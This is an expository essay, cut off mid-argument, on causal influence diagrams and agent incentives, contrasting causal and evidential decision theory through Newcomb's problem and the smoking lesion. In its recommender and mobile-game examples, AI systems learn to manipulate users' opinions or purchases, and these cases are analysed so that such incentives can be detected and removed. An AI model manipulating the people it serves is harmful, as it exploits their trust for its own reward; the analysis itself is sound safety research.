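# Control, response and observation incentives for agents that treat their acts as evidence

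## Acts as causes and acts as evidence

Some researchers in AI safety study the incentives of agents: what an agent has reason to influence, what it has reason to respond to, and what it would like to know before it acts. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows stand for causal links, with special nodes for the agent's decisions and the things it values. An analyst can often tell from the structure of the graph alone which incentives are possible. The definitions behind this method suit an agent that values an act for its effects. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about another kind of agent, which also values an act for what it reveals. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which can be a way to procrastinate and also a sign that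 the air in the room is bad.

It is an open question whether an agent that weighs such signs has incentives concerning the things they are signs of, and whether an analyst could find those incentives in a graph. Stating these questions precisely requires some concepts from the theory of causal graphs and two decision rules that differ by a single symbol.

### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, and following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. X is then a parent of Y, and every variable that can be reached from X by following arrows is a descendant of X. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake may set off an alarm, and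 the alarm influences whether the security company calls. The arrows run burglar → alarm ← earthquake, and alarm → call.

The graph fixes only this structure. To turn it into a model one adds, for each variable, its probabilities given its parents. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

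Even without the probabilities, a test called d-separation shows whether two variables must be independent given the variables already observed. To apply it, one traces every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and examines each run of three neighbouring nodes, which can have one of three patterns.

In a **chain**, such as burglar → alarm → call, information passes between the two ends until someone observes the middle node. A call from the alarm company is evidence of a burglary, but someone who already hears the alarm learns nothing more about a burglary from the call.

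A **fork** has a common cause in the middle. If a genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer, then smoking ← lesion → cancer is a fork, and smoking is evidence of cancer even if it doesn't cause it. Observing the middle node blocks the path here too. Once a doctor knows whether a patient has the lesion, also knowing whether the patient smokes doesn't help predict cancer.

A **collider** behaves the opposite way. In burglar → alarm ← earthquake, the two causes are independent until someone observes the alarm or a descendant of it, such as the call. Suppose each cause has probability 0.1, either one always triggers the alarm, and nothing else does. Once the alarm rings, the probability of a burglar is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Learning that an earthquake occurred lowers it to 0.1 again, because the earthquake already explains the alarm.

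A path is active if every run of three nodes along it lets information through. Two variables are d-connected if at least one active path joins them, and d-separated otherwise. D-separated variables are independent whatever probabilities one puts into the graph, but d-connected variables are only guaranteed to be dependent for some choice of probabilities, because two paths can cancel out. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphical tests for incentives have the same limitation and can overestimate how many incentives exist.

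### Conditioning and intervening

Someone who hears a burglar alarm ring should think a burglar more likely, unless they set it off themselves by pressing the test button. The security company may well call in either case.

Hearing the alarm is an example of conditioning, which means updating one's beliefs on learning a variable's value. The update applies to beliefs about the variable's causes as well as its effects. Pressing the button is an intervention, written do(X=x), in which something outside the model sets X to x regardless of its usual causes. To calculate the result, we remove the factor for X from the product above and substitute x wherever X appears as a parent. This removes the arrows into X but keeps the arrows out of it, so the intervention can change beliefs about X's descendants but not its ancestors.

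In the lesion graph, the joint probability is P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion). Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. The share with the lesion is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 among smokers and 0.1 among non-smokers. Under do(smoking), the factor P(smoking | lesion) is removed, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.5.

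Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians call this pattern confounding. Conditional expectations compare people who actually smoke with people who don't, while interventional expectations compare a world where everybody smokes with a world where nobody does.

We call a variable upstream of a decision if it is statistically linked to the decision but is not one of its causal descendants. The lesion is upstream of smoking. A prediction of what somebody will do is also upstream of the act, even if it does not cause the act.

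### Two rules for choosing

Let D be the decision, d a possible act and U the utility. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state the two rules side by side. A causal agent picks the act with the highest value of

E[U | do(D=d), observations]

and an evidential agent picks the act with the highest value of

E[U | D=d, observations].

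The causal agent and the evidential agent both condition on their observations, but the causal agent treats its act as an intervention, while the evidential agent treats its act as further evidence.

In Everitt, Leike and Hutter's formulation, when there is nothing to observe, both agents average the utility of an act d over the possible values of a hidden state s, such as the presence of a lesion. The evidential agent weights each value by P(s | d), and the causal agent weights it by P(s). The two can disagree only if P(s | d) differs from P(s) for some state that the act does not influence. The evidential agent must also give each act it considers a nonzero probability, because P(s | d) is undefined when d has probability zero.

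This debate started long before anyone applied the do-notation to it. According to the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter that an agent should replace the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I did this, that state would obtain." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978, distinguishing an act's value as news from its effectiveness in achieving goals. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis then found versions of causal decision theory that don't need such conditionals. In Lewis's version, the agent averages an act's value over hypotheses about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts, weighting each hypothesis by its unconditional probability.

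Causal graphs entered the debate in 1994, when Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the dispute was misplaced. They held that it comes down to whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Hitchcock extended their proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Schwarz raises three problems for the proposal in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, and suggests that fixing them leads back to more or less what Lewis and Skyrms already had. The choice of formulation makes no difference in the two standard examples, because every version gives the upstream state its unconditional probability.

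### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the rules conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left the box empty.

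| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There is no arrow between the choice and the prediction in either direction, because the prediction came first and the agent cannot see it. MacDermott and colleagues explain the correlation by a common cause, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. The result is a fork, choice ← predisposition → prediction, with further arrows from the choice and the prediction to the money. They later replace the predisposition with a node for the agent's decision rule, in what they call a mechanised graph.

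For the evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

The causal agent assigns some probability p to the million already being there. Taking only one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At p = 0.5, these values are $500,000 and $501,000. Whatever p is, taking both boxes makes the agent $1,000 richer.

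Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the rules conflict as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. The conflict also requires that nothing else the agent knows should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given its choice. In Neal's example of how this can fail, a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice is then no evidence about the box, so under the evidential rule she should also take both. Making both boxes transparent has the same effect, because observing the contents blocks the path through the fork.

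Philosophers have never agreed on the right answer. Everitt, Leike and Hutter cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. The usual argument for one box is that people who take it nearly always leave rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that anyone who left with a million could have had a thousand more. Neal agrees with them about any predictor that could be built today. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, so the agent could not rule out being the simulation. Its choice might well cause the million to be there, in which case even a causal agent should take one box.

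### A smoking lesion

The lesion example needs payoffs to become a decision problem. Suppose cancer reduces utility by 100 units and smoking adds 10. The lesion always causes cancer, and nothing else does. Real cigarettes do cause cancer, but the example depends on assuming that smoking doesn't. As before, half the population has the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. These figures are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. The agent does not know whether it has the lesion.

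| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lesion, conditioning on the act | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected utility for the evidential agent | 10 − 90 = −80 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Probability of the lesion, intervening on the act | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility for the causal agent | 10 − 50 = −40 | 0 − 50 = −50 |

The evidential agent compares −80 with −10 and abstains. The causal agent compares −40 with −50 and smokes.

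The lesion case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. One act carries a small sure bonus, and a much larger stake depends on an upstream variable. The evidential agent gives up the bonus whenever taking it is strong enough evidence of a bad outcome that the expected loss exceeds the bonus. In the lesion case, the act shifts the probability by 0.8 and the stake is 100, so the expected loss of 80 outweighs the bonus of 10. In Newcomb's problem, the shift is 0.98 and the stake is $1,000,000, so the expected loss is $980,000 against a bonus of $1,000.

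Many people who would take one box nevertheless think it silly to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Everitt, Leike and Hutter work through a variant in which an agent must decide whether to pet a kitten, and a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half the population has the parasite, and 80% of the infected pet the kitten, compared with 20% of the healthy. The evidential agent expects −7 from petting and −2 from refraining, so it refrains. Everitt, Leike and Hutter count both this and the causal agent's choice to take both boxes as failures, and conclude that neither rule is the final answer.

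Sjölander observes that a strict follower of either rule acts only on its model of the world. If everybody were like that, and the lesion did not affect their models, it could not influence who smokes. The correlation behind the 90% and 10% figures therefore has to come from people who choose in some other way, and the evidential agent has to believe that the figures still apply to it. Someone who doubts that belief will doubt the example, and MacDermott and colleagues report that philosophers question whether the example is well defined. It is still useful for testing definitions because the lesion affects utility and is correlated with the act, but the act cannot affect the lesion.

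### The missing theory of incentives

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues gave graphical tests for incentives to observe a variable and incentives to intervene on it, in influence diagrams with a single decision. One limitation they listed was that these diagrams "effectively assume that agents follow causal decision theory", since no information flows backwards from a decision node. They added that intervention incentives make sense only for agents that reason causally about the world, which not all agents do. They thought another theory of incentives might be possible for agents that don't.

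Later papers developed the causal side further. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduced definitions of what an agent has reason to control with its decision and what it has reason to respond to. *Agent Incentives* (2021) tied these definitions more closely to causation. It contains pairs of diagrams. In each pair, both diagrams meet an older, weaker standard for being causal, but only the one with the full causal structure gives the right incentives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects incentives with intention, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers causal interventions in settings with several agents.

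In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues raised the question again. They wrote that earlier incentive analysis had dealt with agents that use causal decision theory, but that "agents following different decision theories will face different incentives". They hoped mechanised graphs could be used to analyse the incentives in each case, but they left that analysis to others, and no accepted theory has appeared since.

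Such a theory would have to account for the lesion. No directed path leads from smoking to the lesion, so a definition based on what the decision causes would leave it out. Yet the evidential agent gives up 10 units of pleasure solely because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Influence diagrams add to the difficulty. They assign no probabilities to the decision node until someone supplies a policy, so they cannot represent that 90% of people with the lesion smoke. To compare the two rules, MacDermott and colleagues had to abandon strict influence diagrams and put a probability distribution on the decision itself.

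## The four existing incentive definitions and what each assumes

*Agent Incentives* defines four incentives exactly and gives a graphical test for each. A variable has value of information if the agent would gain from seeing it before deciding, and a response incentive if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. It has value of control if the agent would gain from choosing how the variable behaves, and an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision affects utility through it. All four definitions use a model that adds decisions and utilities to a causal graph.

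### Structural causal influence models

In the causal graphs described so far, every variable has a table of probabilities given its parents. In a structural causal model it has a deterministic function instead, plus a noise term:

V = f(parents of V, noise for V)

The noise term stands for everything outside the model that affects V. The noise terms of different variables are independent, and once their values are set, the functions determine everything else. In the lesion example, whether somebody smokes would depend on the lesion and on a noise term for everything else that inclines people to smoke.

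The intervention do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. W_x is the value that another variable W then takes. Because the noise is the same, W_x is what W would have been in the same case if X had been x. Tables of probabilities don't determine this, since they only describe how a whole population would change.

A structural causal influence model, which goes back to a 2002 proposal by Philip Dawid, adds decision and utility nodes to a structural causal model. Every variable except the decision has a function. The agent supplies the decision's function, its policy π, which turns its observations (and possibly random noise) into an act. Adding the policy gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and expectations have their usual meaning. A policy is optimal if it maximises E_π[U], where U is the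 sum of all the utility nodes. The four definitions apply to models with a single decision D.

A model with all its functions and probabilities specified either has a given incentive or lacks it. A graph *admits* the incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. The graphical tests determine whether a graph admits an incentive, so they can rule it out for every model with that graph but can't show that a particular model has it.

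*Agent Incentives* applies the tests to two examples. In the first, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades. A student's race influences which high school they attend, high school influences education, and education influences the grade. The system sees the student's high school and gender. Its decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. The example assumes that gender has no effect on education or grades.

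In the second example, a recommender system chooses posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. It sees a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's influenced opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions determine the clicks.

### Value of information

An observation X is material if the agent would do worse without it, meaning that deleting the arrow from X to the decision D lowers the highest expected utility any policy can attain. A variable X has value of information if it is material once the arrow X → D is added, if it is missing. This second definition excludes descendants of D, because an arrow from one of them back to D would create a loop.

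The test is to add the arrow and check whether X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. X is a requisite observation if it is d-connected and nonrequisite otherwise.

High school is requisite because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy is active. Gender is nonrequisite. Conditioning on the predicted grade blocks the path gender → predicted grade → accuracy. This also opens the collider gender → predicted grade ← high school, but the system observes the high school too, which blocks the path there. Race has no value of information either, since it adds no information about the grade once the system observes the high school.

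The soundness of the test follows from d-separation. Given everything else the agent sees, a nonrequisite observation is independent of every utility that the agent can affect, so the agent cannot do better by using it. Completeness is harder to prove, because a variable can be statistically linked to utility without being useful, for example if it adds the same bonus to every act. Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this in a proof they attempted in 1999. *Agent Incentives* proves completeness by constructing, for every graph that passes the test, a model in which the agent needs X.

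### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if, for some intervention do(X=x) and some setting of the noise,

D_x ≠ D.

X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, intervening on X can change the decision while the policy stays fixed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, illustrate this with Mr Jones, who checks the weather forecast to decide whether to water his lawn. A change in the weather changes the forecast and therefore his decision. He also sees whether the newspaper has arrived, but he has no reason to take it into account. The groundwater level matters to the lawn, but it can't change his decision because it doesn't influence anything he sees.

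The graphical test first deletes the arrows into the decision D from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the graph's minimal reduction. The original graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. In the grade example, the arrow from gender is deleted but the path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

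Response incentives are closely related to counterfactual fairness, which counts a decision as unfair if it would have been different had the person's race or gender been different. *Agent Incentives* proves that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. For a system that predicts students' grades, one remedy is to stop showing it which high school a student attended. Race then loses its response incentive but gains value of information, because it would now help to predict the grade. Before the change, race had a response incentive but no value of information, so neither implies the other.

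The test is sound because any optimal policy keeps the same expected utility when its nonrequisite observations are replaced with constant values that could occur. The new policy is therefore also optimal, and if the minimal reduction has no path from X to D, this new policy can't respond to X.

*Agent Incentives* describes a model in which the agent's decision D has to match a hidden sign S, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Utility is D × S. In the simplest case the agent observes W = X × S, and X is normally 1, so the agent copies W and always gets a utility of 1. If X is set to 0, W carries no information about the sign, and no policy can keep matching it. Every optimal policy therefore responds to X. In more complicated graphs, the path from W to the utility may pass through colliders. Other observations then reveal whether neighbouring hidden signs agree, and the agent multiplies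 all these observations together to recover the sign it needs.

### Value of control

Suppose the agent could choose not only its policy but also the function that determines X. X has positive value of control if this would help:

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g]

Here g is a new function for X with the same inputs as the old one. Replacing the old function with g is a soft intervention, which can set X to a constant or let X keep depending on its parents.

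The graph admits value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. If the path avoids the decision, the agent would gain from X's direct effect on utility. If it runs through the decision, controlling X could make the agent's observations more useful. For example, Mr Jones might want to control the forecast to make it more accurate.

If there is no such path, a policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations does equally well whatever function X has, so the test is sound. A simple model for each kind of path shows that the test is also complete. When the path avoids the decision, X is 0 by default and every later variable copies it, so setting X to 1 raises utility by 1. When the path runs through the decision, the hidden-sign model also works, but with X at 0 by default, and the agent would gain by setting it to 1.

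In the recommender example, the minimal reduction is the whole graph, and every variable apart from the decision admits value of control. That includes the user's original opinions, which the system cannot influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, saw this as a shortcoming of earlier incentive analysis. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Similarly, a pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. The paper introduced the response incentive and what it called the control incentive to describe only what an agent can do.

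### Instrumental control incentives

The control incentive, now called the instrumental control incentive, counts only the influence that the agent has through its decision. Its definition relies on a nested counterfactual, U_{X_d}. This is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under the act d, while the agent still carried out the act that its policy prescribes. One can work it out in two steps:

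1. Set D to d, run the model, and note the value of X.
2. Run the model again with the same noise and the agent's actual policy, but force X to take the value from step 1.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes, if for every optimal policy π* some alternative act d makes a difference:

E_π*[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E_π*[U | observations]

Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that influences the world only through X and another that influences it in every other way. X has the incentive if the first copy affects utility.

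A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives a numerical example. A recommender picks a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. A post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. A post about pandas has a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on one comes to love pandas and clicks on all the later panda posts. Five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.97 expected clicks. Five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2, and no other sequence does better.

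Let X be the user's opinion of pandas after seeing the posts, and let d be the choice of five cat posts. Under d, the opinion stays as it was, so U_{X_d} is the number of clicks on five panda posts from a user who never comes to love pandas. With a 40% chance of a click for each post, the expected number is 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.66. This differs from 2, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

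The graph admits this incentive if and only if it has a directed path D → … → X → … → U. X may also be the utility node at the end of the path. The proof of soundness looks at the two ways such a path can be missing:

- If no directed path leads from D to X, then X_d = X for every act d and every setting of the noise. Forcing X to take the value X_d changes nothing.
- If no directed path leads from X to U, then changing X can't change U, whatever value X takes.

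In both cases U_{X_d} = U, so there is no incentive. For each graph that has the path, completeness requires only one model with the incentive. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and let all other variables be 0. The best act is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X takes the value it would have had under the act 0, the variables after it copy that 0 up to the utility node, so U_{X_0} = 0.

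The table applies all four tests to both examples.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade prediction** | | | | |
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Actual grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Accuracy | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |
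| **Content recommendation** | | | | |
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

To keep the recommender from manipulating its users, *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding it for the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions then no longer affect utility, so the incentive to control them disappears. In the panda example, the system would compare 0.97 with 0.66 and show cats. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, instead proposes rewarding the clicks that users would have given if they had first seen posts that don't change their opinions. Nobody can observe those clicks directly, but Carey cites work that infers them, under certain assumptions, from gradual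 shifts in users' behaviour.

### An objection to the control incentive

When Carey and colleagues first proposed changing the recommender's reward, they warned that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable can act as a proxy for it. Armstrong and Gorman criticised the proposal by giving an example of such a proxy.

In their example, a mobile game uses a system to choose an opponent for each new player, aiming to maximise what the player then spends. Someone who loses to an opponent with a flashy, expensive weapon may conclude the weapon is worth buying, even if it is no better than a cheap one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the developers have the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. This works if the choice is between an opponent with a plain sword and one with a flashy sword, since the player learns the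 same skills from either.

But if the flashy weapon is a mace, a player who loses to it will rank maces more highly and also start learning to use one. The system never observes players who have learned about maces but kept their original ranking, so its data don't show what they would buy. It could correctly attribute the purchases to the ranking, but it could equally well attribute them to the new skills, in which case it will go on promoting the mace. If a few players do learn about maces without changing their ranking, they may be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who takes no interest in a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks.

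The researchers who defined the incentive agreed in the comments that a system without a control incentive on X may still influence X as a side effect, especially if X and the utility are statistically dependent. They had meant the incentive to capture the agent's instrumental goals, and they added the word "instrumental" to its name to clarify this. Armstrong answered that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating X. The researchers accepted that there might be "interesting subtleties", and the exchange ended without a solution.

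The reply supports the definition better than it supports the changed reward. In a graph that includes the player's skills, a directed path still leads from the choice of opponent through those skills to predicted purchases, so the test correctly shows that an incentive on the skills is possible. But the example undermines the inference from "no incentive on the ranking" to "no manipulation of the ranking".

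Carey later introduced the impact incentive, a separate notion for side effects. It is present if every optimal policy moves a variable further than some threshold from its value under a baseline policy. The variable no longer has to lie on a path to utility, and the graph only needs directed paths from the decision to the variable and from the decision to a utility node.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe another case in which the definition doesn't match the agent's behaviour. In some learning systems, an "actor" chooses acts and a "critic" scores them. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic is trained to predict the reward. Because accurate scores reflect the acts' effects on the world, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world, although no path leads from the state of the world to the actor's own utility.

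### Where the definitions assume a causal agent

The assumption that the arrows in the graph stand for causal links is easy to confuse with the assumption that the agent values its acts for their effects.

Value of information doesn't need the first assumption, as *Agent Incentives* notes, but the other three incentives do. Suppose Y influences X, and the agent observes X. Reversing the arrow between them and adjusting the probabilities keeps the joint distribution the same under every policy. But it removes the directed path from Y to the decision, so the graph no longer shows a possible response incentive on Y. An agent can still be evidential when the arrows are causally accurate. It can know exactly how the lesion causes cancer and still treat its own smoking as evidence that it will get cancer.

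The definition of the instrumental control incentive contains the assumption about the agent, because X_d is the value of X under do(D=d), and no choice of d can alter an upstream variable. Replacing the optimal policies in the definition with the policies an evidential agent would choose does not remove this assumption. *Agent Incentives* does not discuss that substitution, but its soundness proof covers it, because X_d = X under any policy if D doesn't cause X.

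None of the other three definitions involves an intervention on the decision. The test for a response incentive is to intervene on X and see whether the decision changes. Value of information involves adding an arrow, and value of control involves changing the mechanism that produces X. An evidential agent could face any of these changes. The causal assumption enters mainly through what counts as an optimal policy. In a structural causal influence model, the probability of any variable that isn't a descendant of the decision is the same under every policy. In the lesion example, the fact that abstaining is a sign of good health therefore doesn't count in its favor, and smoking is optimal.

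The same assumption explains why the test for value of information counts only the utility nodes downstream of the decision. If no policy can change the expected value of the others, the agent can ignore them. The lesion example shows what this leaves out. Suppose we draw it with two utility nodes, the pleasure of smoking and the harm from cancer:

smoking → pleasure

lesion → harm

Only pleasure is downstream of the decision, and the lesion is d-separated from pleasure, so by this test the lesion has no value of information. This is correct for the causal agent, which gains 10 units from smoking whether or not it has the lesion. But the evidential agent abstains because of the harm node, which the test leaves out, and it would smoke if it could see whether it had the lesion. The response incentive and value of control have the same problem, because the minimal reduction uses the same test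 to decide which observations to delete.

Most of the definitions also assume that the rest of the world stays the same when the agent's situation changes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when other agents are involved. An adversary who knows the agent has gained information may behave more cautiously, and the agent may even end up worse off. Carey adds that if another player observes and responds to the agent's policy, there may be incentives along pathways the original graph doesn't show.

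### The tests applied to Newcomb's problem

To draw Newcomb's problem as an influence diagram, we make the choice of boxes the decision and the money the utility, and draw arrows from the choice and the prediction to the money. We can draw an arrow to the prediction from the predisposition that explains the predictor's success, but we can't draw one from the predisposition to the choice. This is because an arrow into a decision means the agent observes that variable, and the agent doesn't observe its predisposition.

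The graph has no directed path from the choice to the prediction, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the prediction. It also has no directed path from the prediction to the choice, which rules out a response incentive. Carey's impact incentive is ruled out too, because it requires the variable to be a descendant of the decision.

The prediction has value of control, because an agent that could set it would have the million put in the opaque box and then take both boxes. The graph also admits value of information for the prediction, but with Newcomb's payoffs it has none for the causal agent, which takes both boxes whatever it learns.

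For the evidential agent, the prediction settles the matter, but neither the instrumental control incentive nor the response incentive registers this.

Value of control picks out the prediction, but it is too broad to be the missing notion, because it also picks out variables that don't affect the evidential agent's choice. Suppose the organisers also toss a fair coin and pay the agent an extra $500 if it lands heads. The coin occupies the same place in the graph as the prediction, with an arrow to the money and no directed path to or from the choice, so all four tests give the same results for both. But the agent's choice is no evidence of how the coin will land, so the coin makes no difference to what the evidential agent does. If the predictor also guessed at random, the evidential agent would take both boxes, and the diagram would be the same.

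## Why the two kinds of agent agree in an ordinary influence diagram

In the influence diagram of Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the agent's predisposition to its choice. An evidential agent that believed this diagram would take both boxes, because the million would be equally likely to be there whatever the agent chose, and taking both would add $1,000.

The same reasoning applies to every influence diagram with a single decision, provided the agent observes everything that influences the decision. The evidential agent and the causal agent then rank the acts identically, so they can disagree only if the diagram leaves something out.

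### The proof

Suppose Mr Jones waters his lawn when the forecast is dry. A neighbour who sees him watering can infer the forecast, and so learns something about the weather. Mr Jones learns nothing about the weather from his own watering, because he has already read the forecast.

To prove this in general, let pa_D be the values of everything the agent observes before deciding. The agent's policy π chooses the act d with probability π(d | pa_D). Assume for now that this probability is positive for every act.

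1. The probability of any complete state of affairs is π(d | pa_D) × R, where R is the product of the factors for all the other variables.
2. The evidential agent considers only the states of affairs that match its observations and include the act d. To get conditional probabilities, it divides the probability of each one by their sum. The factor π(d | pa_D) is the same in all of them, so it cancels, leaving R / (sum of R).
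3. The causal agent intervenes on D, which removes the factor π(d | pa_D) at the start. Conditioning on the observations again gives R / (sum of R).

The two agents therefore assign the same probability to every outcome, and

E[U | D=d, pa_D] = E[U | do(D=d), pa_D].

The two kinds of agent agree because the only open paths from D lead forwards, and those carry the effects of the act. Any path that leaves D backwards must first pass through a parent of D. That parent's arrow points into D, so it can't be a collider on the path, and because the agent observes it, it blocks the path. This agreement is a special case of the rule in Judea Pearl's do-calculus for when an observation can replace an intervention. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) gives a version for graphs in which acts have no parents, so everything that an act doesn't cause is independent of it.

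Since the two agents prefer the same acts after every observation, they have the same optimal policies. Adding an observation or changing a variable's function produces another ordinary diagram, where they also agree. All four incentive definitions therefore give the same results for both agents, and the graphical tests remain sound and complete. This last step is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem.

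### Hidden causes of the decision

If a hidden variable H also influences the act, the factor for the decision becomes P(d | pa_D, h), which can differ between states consistent with the same observations. The factor no longer cancels, so the act becomes evidence about H. The two agents can then disagree if H also affects utility through a path that does not include the decision, as the lesion does.

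The agreement can also fail if something depends on the agent's decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither agent can find out what the code will do except by making its own decision. The shared code is a hidden cause of both acts, so cooperating is evidence that the other agent will cooperate. The evidential agent therefore cooperates, while the causal agent defects.

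### Probabilities for one's own acts

The evidential rule requires a probability for each of the agent's own acts, because P(s | d) is defined as P(s and d) divided by P(d). Influence diagrams don't specify these probabilities, but in the ordinary case the policy cancels from the ratio, so any positive values give the same result.

With a hidden cause, the evidential agent's choice depends on the numbers. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 56% of people with it smoke, compared with 44% of those without it. The probability of the lesion is then 0.12 higher given smoking than given abstaining. With a loss of 100 at stake, that difference amounts to an expected loss of 12, which outweighs the pleasure of 10, so the agent abstains. If the figures were 54% and 46%, it would smoke.

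Some philosophers deny that an agent can have probabilities for its own acts while it is still deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Isaac Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction, and that Newcomb's problem therefore rests on a mistake. One difficulty is that we usually measure someone's probabilities by the bets they would accept, and a bet on their own act may change what they do. James Joyce answers that a deliberating agent can have these probabilities even if bets can't measure them. He adds that an agent who regards herself as free need not base them on past evidence about her behaviour. If that is right, it is less clear why statistics about other smokers should settle what the evidential agent believes about itself.

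Acts with probability zero cause a different problem. The evidential rule doesn't define their value, so an agent that is certain it will take both boxes can't work out what taking one would be worth. Everitt, Leike and Hutter avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every act a positive probability in every hidden state. They accept the awkward consequence that the agent follows a deterministic policy while its model treats its acts as uncertain.

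Another approach is to let the probability of the act shrink towards zero and take the limit of P(s | d). This works in an ordinary diagram because P(s | d) is the same for every positive probability of the act. With a hidden cause, the limit depends on what might make the agent do something it is almost sure it won't do. Suppose two predispositions are equally likely, and the agent takes one box with probability 9ε under the first and ε under the second. However small ε is, taking one box raises the probability of the first predisposition to 0.9. If the agent takes one box with probability ε under both, doing so is no evidence about its predisposition.

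### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that a rational agent who knows its own beliefs and desires can follow the evidential rule and still take both boxes. His argument is called the tickle defence, after a thought experiment in which you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have noticed the tickle, your choice gives you no further information about the money.

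Eells thought that an agent's beliefs and desires could always play the part of the tickle. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in probabilities. It has three main premises:

1. The hidden cause C influences the act A only through the agent's beliefs and desires, T.
2. C does not influence the rule by which the agent gets from its beliefs and desires to an act. Eells thought that whatever made the agent rational, such as its training, would overwhelm any such influence.
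3. The agent knows T when it acts.

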